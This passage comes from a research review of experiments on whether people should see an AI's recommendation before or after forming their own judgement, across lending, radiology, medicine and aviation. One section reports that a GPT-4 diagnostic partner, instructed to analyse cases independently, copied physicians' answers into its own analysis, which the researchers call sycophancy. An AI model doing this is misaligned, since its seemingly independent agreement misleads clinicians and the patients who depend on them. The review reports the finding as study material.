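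Other participants received advice on every case after their first prediction, on random cases, or on none. One more group received advice exactly when the AI's prediction was closer than the person's to the true outcome, which no real system could know in advance. People made better predictions with the learned policy than with fixed approaches to giving advice, and they also responded to the advice more positively. Noti and Chen argue that the policy preserves what people do well because it withholds advice when they are likely to be right.

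This is a mixed workflow with a manual-first stage, because the system needs the person's provisional judgement to determine whether to offer advice. In lending, the system would have to learn when officers need help without outcome data for rejected applicants. Officers would also soon notice that the absence of advice is informative. If the baker's officer enters 30% and no advice appears, she may take this as confirmation, even though the system may have withheld advice only because it could not predict with confidence that advice would help.

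### Evidence and comments in place of a recommendation

A system can also give evidence for and against whichever hypothesis the person is considering, without recommending an answer. Le and colleagues tested this approach, called evaluative AI, in *Towards the New XAI*. If the loan officer thinks the baker will repay, she might see that his steady turnover supports this and that his short credit history counts against it. She could then look at the evidence for default.

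In their experiments, people who worked this way made more accurate decisions than people who received a recommendation, and relied less on the AI when it was wrong. They also did better than people who saw only an explanation. However, they under-relied on the AI slightly more than people who received a recommendation. The design gives people no AI verdict to anchor on, but they still have to pick a sensible hypothesis to examine. An officer who forms her own judgement first and asks only about that view could use the system to confirm it.

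Reicherts and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, compared two assistants for investment decisions. ExtendAI commented on a plan and reasons that participants had written down, while RecommendAI proposed what to do. ExtendAI fitted better into people's own thinking and led to slightly better outcomes, but RecommendAI offered more new ideas and took less effort. The study was small and each person used both assistants, so the difference in outcomes is weak evidence. The difference in ideas makes sense because comments on a plan tend to stay close to it, whereas a recommendation may raise something the person overlooked.

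### The fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) examines which cases a person should see at all. Participants classified statements drawn from Wikipedia as true or false, and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true were true. In the first stage, 1,501 people each assessed 30 statements with the AI's estimate on the screen.

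Their method needs only one curve from these data. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the chance that a person who sees x classifies the statement correctly. Someone who simply follows the AI is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The best policy is then:

let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise show x to a person, who decides

When the AI gave 50%, following it would have been no better than tossing a coin, while people were right 62% of the time. A person should therefore decide those cases. When the AI gave less than 33% or more than 69%, people did worse than they would have done by following it, so the AI should decide. (The rule also depends on the shape of the curve. If more precise AI information had made people much lazier, it could have been better to hide some of it.)

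In the second stage, each participant assessed 40 new statements under five policies. The table adds the accuracy of the AI working alone.

| Policy | Correct |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three AI probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
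| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the last policy, but almost all of its benefit comes from dividing up the cases. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added a statistically insignificant 0.2 points. This is unsurprising, since the AI's probability provides little information when the AI is uncertain.

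People under-responded to the AI even though they knew how well calibrated it was. They may have trusted the AI too little or themselves too much. Their answers suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how people combined the AI's probability with what they had found out themselves. People gave roughly the right weight to the AI and too much to their own evidence. In the florist example, this would be like treating her vagueness as four times as common among defaulters as among other borrowers, when it is only twice as common. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people update their beliefs, and the researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance.

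If loan officers have the same bias, telling them how accurate the AI is may help little. Showing them how often their own confident judgements turn out wrong would address the bias more directly. Recording a provisional judgement might make the bias worse, because it gives an officer another reason to hold on to her own evidence. The experiment did not test this, because participants who saw an AI probability saw it at the same time as the statement.

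Agarwal and colleagues left out designs that collect the person's judgement first and then combine it with the AI's, partly because people might exaggerate their views to sway the result. They calculate that the best possible combination of people's answers and the AI's probabilities would have reached only 75.3%. But people gave those answers after seeing the AI's probability, and some had already put in less effort by then. People spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort only modestly weakened people's own evidence.

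The best division of decisions between people and AI will change as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated their calculation with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would still send a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving them all to the AI. People would still be useful where they have information that the AI lacks, as a loan officer often does after visiting a business. People checking claims from Wikipedia rarely have such information.

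### Fairness to the person affected

In *Who Leads the Dance?*, Ling, Shao and Cai (2026) ran three online experiments on how people view two-stage decisions that affect them, covering investments, consumer recommendations and promotions at work. People thought the process was fairer and were more satisfied with it when the AI went before the human. The difference was larger when the outcome was bad for them and when they thought the AI was less capable.

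The order in these experiments also determines whether the human or the AI comes last, so the results may not support AI-first itself. People may just want a human to have the final word, especially after bad news from a system they doubt. A manual-first workflow also gives a human the final word, because the officer returns to the case after seeing the AI's recommendation. A bank that wants its process to seem fair might therefore gain more from telling the baker that an officer made the final decision than from changing when the officer saw the recommendation.

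### From crowdworkers to professionals

Crowd experiments are useful for showing that an effect can occur. Agudo and colleagues found that a wrong assessment worsened people's judgements even when the witness statements clearly contradicted it, which gives a bank reason to check for the same problem among its officers. Agudo and colleagues defend their choice of lay participants by citing later work by Green and Chen, in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. But the size of an effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on conditions that crowd experiments leave out.

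The participants' lack of private information matters most. In the loan task, Green and Chen showed participants exactly the seven features that the AI had used. The participants hadn't visited the borrower and knew nothing about the family, so they had no soft information for a manual-first workflow to protect. Laypeople are also often less accurate than the AI, which favours a workflow that makes them follow the AI more, as the earlier arithmetic showed. A small or undetectable effect of order under these conditions is therefore weak evidence about how order affects an officer who knows things the AI doesn't.

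These experiments also differ from professional practice in time and effort. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton found that their participants assessed most cases in less than 10 seconds. People who work that quickly do little thinking that an early recommendation could disrupt. The experiments also last a single session, so participants don't have months in which to learn where the AI tends to go wrong, or to drift into approving whatever it recommends.

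Laboratory results may understate how often professionals agree with an AI. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, only 17% of participants adopted the AI's wrong assessment. The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and they cite a report that officials disagree with it just 3.2% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 3.2% covers both right and wrong assessments. But officials with full caseloads who may have to justify every departure from the system have reasons to agree with it that volunteers paid for a short online task do not.

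## Experiments with clinicians and pilots

Researchers have also tested the order of judgement and recommendation with professionals doing tasks similar to their own work. In two medical experiments, they assigned some clinicians to see an AI's output from the start and others to judge the case first. Experiments with radiologists, emergency staff and pilots addressed other questions, but they help to explain what professionals do with a recommendation.

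### Dog X-rays and the flag threshold

Fogliato and colleagues worked with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI tool. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs. For each of 33 possible findings, they estimated how likely it was, marked it as present or absent, and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and put a red flag on those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output next to the X-ray from the start, which radiologists call concurrent reading. The other eight saw it only after recording provisional judgements, which makes the AI a second reader.

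The reference answers came from an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists. A finding counted as present if at least half the panel had reported it. The researchers favoured images on which the panel had disagreed, because the AI can influence people more on hard cases.

| | AI-first | Manual-first |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
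| Unflagged findings marked as present | 7% | 8% |
| Correct final answers | 91% | 90% |
| Findings marked as present that were present | 42% | 39% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

The first row is hard to interpret because most of the possible findings were absent. The AI flagged only 11% of them, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have agreed with the AI 89% of the time. She would also have been right on 93% of findings, more than either group, while missing every problem the dogs had. Marking nothing was easy because the form set every answer to "no" by default. The second row is more informative because it shows that when the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group was six percentage points more likely than the other group to report it.

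Flagged findings are also easier to see on the X-ray, so that gap alone doesn't show how much the flag influenced radiologists. Fogliato and colleagues therefore looked at findings close to the 60% threshold. A finding with 59% confidence should look much like one with 61%, but only the second has a red flag. If radiologists report the second far more often, the flag is the likely reason.

In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of findings with an AI confidence of 55% to 59% and 48% of those with a confidence of 60% to 65%. In the manual-first group, they reported 25% and 40%. A regression that used all the findings and allowed for the general rise in reporting with AI confidence estimated that crossing the 60% threshold raised the chance of a report by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 in the manual-first group.

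The flags can hardly have caused most of the 11-point jump in the manual-first group, because these radiologists gave their first answers without seeing any flags and revised only 70 of 10,560 answers afterwards. Some of the jump probably reflects real differences between the findings on either side of the line, or a regression curve that fits poorly there. The same distortion would affect the AI-first group, so the 13-point difference between the two jumps is a better estimate of the extra influence of seeing the flags from the start.

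This influence was mostly limited to less serious findings. For flagged findings that did not need immediate care, the AI-first group reported 76% and the manual-first group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs confirmation.

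The 70 revisions amount to a switch rate of about 5%. In 47 of them, the radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged. Manual-first radiologists often spent little time on the AI output, which may be why the extra step did not make them slower. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six.

Radiologists who saw the AI's recommendation first followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong, than those who made their own judgement first. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, against 94% for the manual-first group. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time, against 66% for the manual-first group. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, so the two-point gain on its correct answers outweighs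 the four-point loss on its errors, but the net benefit is small.

The two groups also differed in when they wanted a second opinion from a colleague. When a radiologist reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, the AI-first group wanted one 22% of the time and the manual-first group 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding of any kind, the figures were 1% and 3%. The AI-first radiologists seem to have treated disagreement with the AI as a reason to check, whereas the manual-first radiologists mostly kept their answers. A bank that lets officers refer difficult applications to a colleague might see a similar effect, but it would not show up in a measure of the officer's accuracy alone.

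These results are uncertain because the sample was small. The 25,080 answers came from only 19 radiologists, and each radiologist's habits affect all 1,320 of their answers. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had about a 60% chance of detecting a real one-point difference in agreement with the AI. They also accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. The difference in overall agreement (p = 0.04) meets both standards, but the difference on flagged findings (p = 0.07) meets only the looser one. We can't tell from this experiment whether a one-point difference in accuracy is real.

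### Physicians working with a customised GPT-4

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of order with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote both this study and the veterinary one. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

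The 27 AI-first physicians pasted the case into the system and could read its analysis before writing their own answers. The 43 manual-first physicians answered first, with access to ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave its own analysis, then compared it with theirs, noting where the two agreed and criticising each diagnosis. The physicians then had to revise or confirm their answers. This comparison was optional in the AI-first group, so the two groups differed in more than order.

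For each case, physicians gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two other physicians marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. Fifteen marks were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence. The other four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable because they determine what happens to the patient.

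The AI-first group averaged 85% and the manual-first group 82%. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the gap was 3.0 points in favour of AI-first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The result rules out a large advantage for manual-first in this setting but is compatible with a modest advantage for AI-first or none.

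On the four actionable marks, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026), or about a third of a mark. These marks matter most to a patient, but the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. This was one of several secondary comparisons, and the researchers used a simple t-test, which treats one physician's cases as unrelated and so usually makes a result look more certain than it is. Their analysis of the total score did account for each physician contributing several cases.

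The comparison with unaided physicians also needs care, because the trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75% baseline comes from the manual-first group's provisional judgements, so that group's improvement to 82% combines the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look at the case. The physicians also knew they would get help from the AI, so some may have put less effort into their first answers. However, physicians without AI had a median score of 74% in an earlier trial that used the same cases and marking scheme, which is some reassurance about the baseline.

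The AI's own analyses averaged 87% across 30 responses. The abstract gives 90%, which appears to be the median, since the paper reports a median of 89.5% elsewhere. Neither group of physicians did better than the AI alone.

The figures in the preprint, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), differ only slightly from those in the journal version. The preprint's text gives the number of senior physicians as 41, but its table gives 31, which matches the journal version and is the only one of the two figures that adds up to 70 participants. The AI-first group's advantage over the baseline is 9.8 points in the preprint's abstract and 9.9 in the journal version. The journal version is more cautious about what the results mean, describing them as generating hypotheses rather than confirming them.

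Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians made real use of the AI after committing to an answer. Their actionable score rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, and the number of cases with full marks on that part rose from 61 to 88. Manual-first took longer, at 688 seconds per case against 631, but the difference was not statistically significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six manual-first physicians who had not followed the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers.

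### When the AI sees the physician's answer

In the manual-first design, the researchers instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers, but they gave it those answers from the start. While reading the transcripts, they unexpectedly found signs that it was using the answers in its supposedly independent analysis.

To check, the researchers took 29 AI analyses from each group, covering the same two cases, and compared them with what manual-first physicians had written. The AI included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of 29 analyses when it had not been given a physician's answers, and in 14 of 29 when it had. The share of analyses that completely overlapped with the physician's next steps rose from 24% to 52%.

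Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the human, and link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The check was exploratory, covered only two cases, and relied on a language model to judge whether two diagnoses matched. But the gap on diagnoses is large, and it makes agreement between the physician and the AI less informative. A physician who finds her three diagnoses in the AI's analysis may take this as independent support when the AI has partly copied them from her.

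An AI that repeats the physician's ideas has less to add, which could also explain part of the AI-first group's advantage. The effect is probably limited, since the system listed five diagnoses and could repeat all three of the physician's and still offer two others.

A bank can avoid this problem by having its system assess the application before the officer enters anything and withhold the result until she has finished. Her view then can't affect the AI's assessment, and she still gives her own before seeing it.

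### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring had studied the same question with professionals before they worked on the fact-checking experiment with lay participants. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they and their colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Five chest specialists provided the reference answers.

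The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they became about 4% slower. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse on average with more of it.

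To find out what went wrong, the researchers needed each radiologist's view of the same patient with and without the AI. One group of 33 read every patient under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget the earlier reading. Another group of 35 read each X-ray without the AI and then again with it, as in a manual-first workflow. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using log-odds:

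log-odds with AI = 0.26 × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + 0.87 × log-odds without AI

The radiologists should have given a weight of 1 to both their own view and the AI's evidence. They gave their own view close to that weight but gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of it. When a prediction should have led them to multiply their estimated odds of disease by 4, they multiplied them by about 1.4. They did this even though they had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and had read that it performed about as well as specialists.

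Underweighting alone would have made the AI less helpful, but not harmful. The harm came from the radiologists also mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain condition. A radiologist studies the X-ray and puts the risk at 50%, then learns that the AI puts it at 30%. Taken alone, 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. If she treats it as new evidence and gives it a weight of 0.26, she moves up to 59%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray and is lower than hers, so she should probably have moved down.

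When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists reported higher risks with the AI than without it, although correct updating would have lowered their estimates on average. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that in 21.5% of assessments, a radiologist who ignored the overlap between the AI's information and their own would adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Average error rose in those cases and fell in the quarter of assessments where ignoring the overlap did no harm. In the remaining half or so, error rose slightly. Weighted by frequency, the gains and losses cancel almost exactly.

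This complicates the case for AI-first. If seeing the AI earlier makes people give it more weight, AI-first would correct the mistake of giving its evidence too little weight, but could make the mistake of treating that evidence as independent of their own worse. In the example, a radiologist who gave the AI's evidence its full weight but still treated it as independent would move from 50% to 79%. Manual-first doesn't remove the overlap between her evidence and the AI's either. Telling her which parts of the image or file the AI relied on might help more than changing the order.

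The experiment does not isolate the effect of order, because the groups came from different places and read different numbers of patients. Radiologists who read each X-ray twice in a row had an average error of 0.21, and those in the other two designs averaged 0.22 and 0.23.

Lay participants in the fact-checking experiment made a different mistake. They gave the AI roughly the right weight but gave their own evidence too much. In both cases, people relied too heavily on their own view. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most X-rays should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's assessment with their own.

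### Recommendations in an emergency

In an emergency, unlike in radiology, where the whole image is available from the start, information arrives bit by bit, and people begin to decide before they have all of it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues studied this with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other staff from six US hospital systems. Participants listened to 12 simulated reports on badly injured children, each about 90 seconds long, and had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

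For some cases, the participants had no AI. For others, a display collected and highlighted the facts as they came up in the report. For the rest, the display also gave a recommendation on each treatment at the end of the report. The researchers simulated the AI and made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both the facts and the recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the facts alone as without AI, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The difference between the two displays was not significant either. Participants took about the same time in all three conditions.

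In 134 of 408 decisions, participants answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so it could not have influenced those answers. In most of the others, they had already chosen an answer when it appeared, so in practice the display worked like a manual-first workflow without a rule to enforce it. Participants corrected 15 of the 66 wrong answers they had chosen before a correct recommendation appeared, and abandoned 2 of the 31 right answers they had chosen before a wrong one appeared. In the terms used for Anna and Ben, they under-relied heavily on the recommendations and over-relied very little.

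The accuracy figures also suggest that the recommendations explain only part of the improvement. Without AI, participants were right on 56% of the answers they settled on during the report. In the condition with recommendations, they were right on 64% of such answers, even though they chose them before any recommendation appeared. Some of that difference may arise because participants who later changed a wrong answer are not counted in the early group. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong also had no detectable effect on accuracy.

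Several participants said that a conflicting recommendation made them stop and reconsider, which is the aim of a manual-first workflow. Twelve said they ignored the recommendations. Some worried about the legal consequences of going against a recommendation on record.

Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation can still change what the team does, but it rests on less information. A later one is likely to be more accurate, but the team may already be preparing the blood. They also cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which lay participants under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when AI recommendations came first.

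Two other experiments they cite suggest that more time reduces anchoring in both orders. Given more time, people moved further from a wrong prediction they had seen first, and were also more willing to give up their own first answer for a later recommendation. This conflicts with the four studies by Rebholz and colleagues, which found no such effect from hurrying people. Extra time may help with some tasks, but a bank would have to test whether it helps with its own.

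### Supporting pilots before they need a decision

Aviation may offer a way to avoid choosing between early and late recommendations. When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots must pick another airport. They prepare for this during normal flight by tracking the weather and the runways nearby. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) compared four versions of a support system in a study with 32 professional pilots.

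One version appeared only in an emergency. The pilot selected the type of emergency, and the system ranked the airports and recommended up to three. The second version displayed the surrounding airports throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, but never recommended where to land. The third combined the two, and the fourth had no AI.

Zhang and colleagues expected a recommendation to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the suggested airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. They expected continuous support to let pilots reason forwards from the situation. They found that continuous support helped pilots to think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots accepted it better than recommendations alone. Combined with recommendations, it also led to faster decisions. However, the benefit could be lost when events disrupted the pilots'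 forward reasoning.

In the combined version, the pilots have the AI's help while they form a view but get its answer only when they need to decide, so it is not simply AI-first or manual-first. A lending system could do something similar by highlighting a missing tax return or an unusual drop in the baker's turnover while the officer reads, and giving its 60% risk estimate at the end so that the estimate couldn't shape her reading. The highlights would still influence her, since they direct her attention to what the system can measure and away from what she learned in the shop.

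### Why the results differ

Differences in the AI's accuracy explain much of the apparent conflict with the lay experiments. In both direct tests with clinicians, the AI was more accurate than the people using it, and overall accuracy was slightly higher with AI-first, although neither difference was statistically significant. Agudo and colleagues tested cases in which the AI was wrong, and there manual-first did slightly better. These results fit the earlier prediction that AI-first does better when the AI is clearly more accurate than the person.

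The form of the AI's output seems to affect how willing people are to revise their answers. The veterinary radiologists got a flag and a number, and changed about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. The physicians got a written argument that addressed their own diagnoses, and their actionable scores changed in 44% of cases. The two percentages measure different things, but the difference is large. An argument gives people the reasons behind the AI's view, which Yaniv and Choshen‐Hillel consider the main thing advice usually lacks.

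The task also matters. A radiologist who accepts a flag has to reverse a "no", whereas a physician can add a diagnosis to a list without admitting that the others were wrong. The physicians also had to confirm or revise their answers before going on, while the radiologists could glance at the flags and open the next image. A manual-first workflow for loans would resemble the radiologists' task if loan officers entered only "approve" or "decline". It would be closer to the physicians' task if they listed the main risks and then saw the AI's comments on each.

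Neither direct test gave the professionals information that the AI lacked. The veterinary radiologists had a single image and no notes on the animal, and the physicians pasted the whole case into the system. Agarwal and colleagues did provide such information, and found that the patient's history improved radiologists' readings while the AI's predictions did not. A loan officer who has visited the bakery also has information that the AI lacks. The slight advantage of showing clinicians the AI's recommendation first therefore comes from tests that left out the strongest reason for her to form her own view.

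## Experiments on lending decisions

Lending should be a good place to test the order of human judgement and AI recommendations, because loan officers often know things about a borrower that the AI doesn't. But only one of the main lending experiments randomized the order among loan professionals, and it gave them no information that the AI lacked. The others show how people treat an AI's credit assessment when the order is fixed or when they can choose what to see.

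### Why credit is hard to test

Early results can mislead in lending, because a five-year business loan can fail in its fourth year. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) studied a high-cost UK lender that assigned applicants to examiners more or less at random. They found bias against immigrant and older applicants when they looked at long-run profits, but not when they used the short-run measure the lender used to judge its examiners. An experiment on the order of human judgement and AI recommendations could likewise miss an effect if it tracked only a few months of repayments.

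Lenders can't observe whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can also distort a comparison of the two orders. Suppose a bank tries both orders on live applications, and the officers who see the AI recommendation first approve fewer. Their loans will probably default less often, but the bank can't tell how many good borrowers they turned away. Loan records have the same gap, including those used in *The Value of Man in AI Man*, which come from a Chinese lender whose officers see an AI recommendation when they decide. Experimenters usually avoid the problem by reusing old applications that a lender approved, but this leaves out everyone the lender rejected.

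The two possible errors also cost different amounts. Suppose the bank would earn €8,000 on the baker's loan if he repaid and lose €40,000 if he defaulted. It should approve the loan only if:

chance of repayment > loss from default / (loss from default + gain from repayment)

If a bank earns €8,000 on a repaid loan and loses €40,000 on a default, it breaks even when the probability of repayment is 40,000 / 48,000, or 83%. It should therefore decline applicants whose risk of default is above 17%. One default cancels the earnings on five good loans, so a workflow with ten fewer wrongful rejections and three more defaults would make seven more correct decisions but lose the bank €40,000. Experiments on lending should therefore report wrongful rejections and defaults separately, but many pay participants the same for avoiding either error.

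### Reducing a risk score to a simple message

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tested a way to make AI advice more useful by removing information from it. The loan officer sees only whether the AI's estimate is above or below a cut-off. This simpler message can help someone who gives the AI too little weight, although someone who weighed evidence perfectly would do better with the full estimate.

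Suppose the AI's estimate takes into account everything the loan officer knows, and the bank approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The officer should follow the AI, but she averages its estimate with her own. If she sees only that the AI's estimate is above 50%, she treats it as 75%, the middle of the range.

| AI's estimate of repayment | Officer's own estimate | Her decision with the full estimate | Her decision with "above 50%" |
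|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | Decline (47.5%) | Approve (57.5%) |
| 95% | 20% | Approve (57.5%) | Decline (47.5%) |

Approving is the right decision in both cases. The message helps in the first case because it groups a borderline estimate with much stronger ones. It does harm in the second because it hides how strong the estimate was. Whether it helps overall depends on how common each kind of case is.

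The cut-off affects both what the message recommends and who follows it. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best cut-off is usually close to the point where someone relying on the AI alone would switch from declining to approving. This holds if small changes in the cut-off hardly affect who follows the message, and if the AI's advice is about as good for the people who follow it as for everyone else. That switching point is 50% if the two errors cost the same, and 83% with the baker's figures.

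The experiment involved 149 US loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. After ten practice cases, each specialist decided ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. The applications came from Home Credit, an international lender, and showed the loan amount, yearly payment, income, age, time in the current job and three credit scores. The AI had all of this information. Specialists earned 10 cents for each correct approval or rejection.

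| What the specialist saw with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| AI's full estimate | 69.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the estimate was above 70% | 66.6% |

The message with the 50% cut-off did significantly better than every other condition, while the full estimate was not significantly better than no AI. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with this message, about 7% faster than with the full estimate. The other two cut-offs did not help, so the improvement can't have come from simplicity alone.

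Much of the gain came from approving good borrowers. Wrongful rejections fell from 16.8% of decisions without AI to 11.8% with the 50% message, while wrongful approvals fell from 15.4% to 13.3%. Specialists mostly approved an application when they thought repayment was more likely than not, so their mistakes came mainly from how they combined the evidence. None of the applicants to whom the AI gave a 33% chance or less of repaying did so, yet specialists approved 13% of them when shown the full estimate and 9% when shown the message.

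Neither kind of AI output helped specialists who had a firm negative view. When they put the chance of repayment at 33% or lower, they were right 58% to 59% of the time, whether they saw no AI output, the full estimate or the 50% message. The 50% message helped most when specialists were unsure, raising their accuracy from 65% without AI to 73%.

Both errors had the same effect on specialists' pay, so these results are hard to apply to a bank's profits. With the 50% message, specialists approved about 56 good loans and 13 bad ones in every 100 decisions. At the baker's costs, those loans would have lost money overall, although specialists paid on such terms would presumably have approved fewer. The advantage over the full estimate is also less certain among the 96 people recruited through LinkedIn and Indeed. It was still about 4 percentage points, but after adjustment for which applications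 each person saw, it fell to 1.8 and was no longer statistically significant.

Following the AI every time would have given 82% correct decisions, so the specialists' own judgement lowered accuracy in every condition. The test therefore favours any design that makes people follow the AI more. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information the AI lacks, such as interviews. In the fact-checking experiment, where participants could find their own evidence, a similar simplification made almost no difference.

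### What happened when the order varied

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2024) registered this experiment as a trial with loan underwriters before running it. They planned to vary whether the AI signal or the application came first, and whether people estimated the chance of repayment after seeing only the application. The paper on the experiment gives the trial's registration number, and Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) give the same number for the experiment in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, when registering a follow-up on signals tailored to individual underwriters.

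The order of the two pieces of information varied, but the application came first in 90% of cases. Specialists gave an estimate between the two in 90% of cases. These choices were independent, so there were four possible sequences.

| Sequence before the final decision | Share of cases | Workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Application, estimate, AI signal | 81% | Manual-first |
| Application, AI signal | 9% | AI-first, with time to read the case |
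| AI signal, estimate, application | 9% | AI-first |
| AI signal, application | 1% | AI-first |

Dreyfuss and Hoong found no significant effect of the order or of asking for an estimate in between. Approval rates differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two orders, and final estimates of repayment differed by 0.4 points. Asking for the intermediate estimate changed approval rates by 2.3 points.

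This is weak evidence that the order doesn't matter. Based on the standard error, the true difference in approval rates could be up to about 3.5 points in either direction. The analysis also includes the condition without AI, where there was no AI signal to show first, so specialists saw an AI signal before the application in only about 600 decisions.

A larger problem is that average approval rates can't show whether specialists followed the AI more often. Suppose the AI recommends approving 60 of 100 applications and rejecting 40. If seeing its advice first led specialists to approve four more of the 60 and four fewer of the 40, eight decisions would change but the approval rate would stay the same. Dreyfuss and Hoong did not test whether the order affected accuracy or the time taken.

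The published figures allow a rough calculation of accuracy. For the conditions with AI, the breakdown by type of error seems to cover only the manual-first cases, since it includes 81% of the decisions. Subtracting those cases from the overall results leaves the AI-first cases.

| What the AI showed | Correct, manual-first | Correct, AI-first (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Full estimate | 69.9% of 1,195 | About 69.5% of 295 |
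| Whether the estimate was above 50% | 74.9% of 1,209 | About 69% of 281 |

With the full estimate, the order made almost no difference. With the simple message, manual-first did about six points better, which is about as large a gap as chance could plausibly produce with so few AI-first cases. The gap would also be surprising, because the AI was much more accurate than the specialists, which should favour AI-first. It is better treated as a reason to repeat the test with equal groups than as a finding.

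Even with a larger sample, this design could not detect whether officers at a bank that used AI-first for every application would gradually read the files less closely. The order changed from one application to the next, and most cases were manual-first, so specialists may have kept the same habits throughout.

### When overriding the AI helps

In a field experiment called "The Power of Disagreement", Tian Lu of Arizona State University varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. He explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and usually worth following. Evaluators and the algorithm together still did better than either alone, because the evaluators corrected a few of its mistakes.

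Showing evaluators the factors hardly changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but made their overrides more selective and effective. Evaluators were most likely to improve a decision when the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other or its recommendation. For example, a system might recommend declining the baker's loan while listing his steady turnover and clean payment record as the main factors. Evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often.

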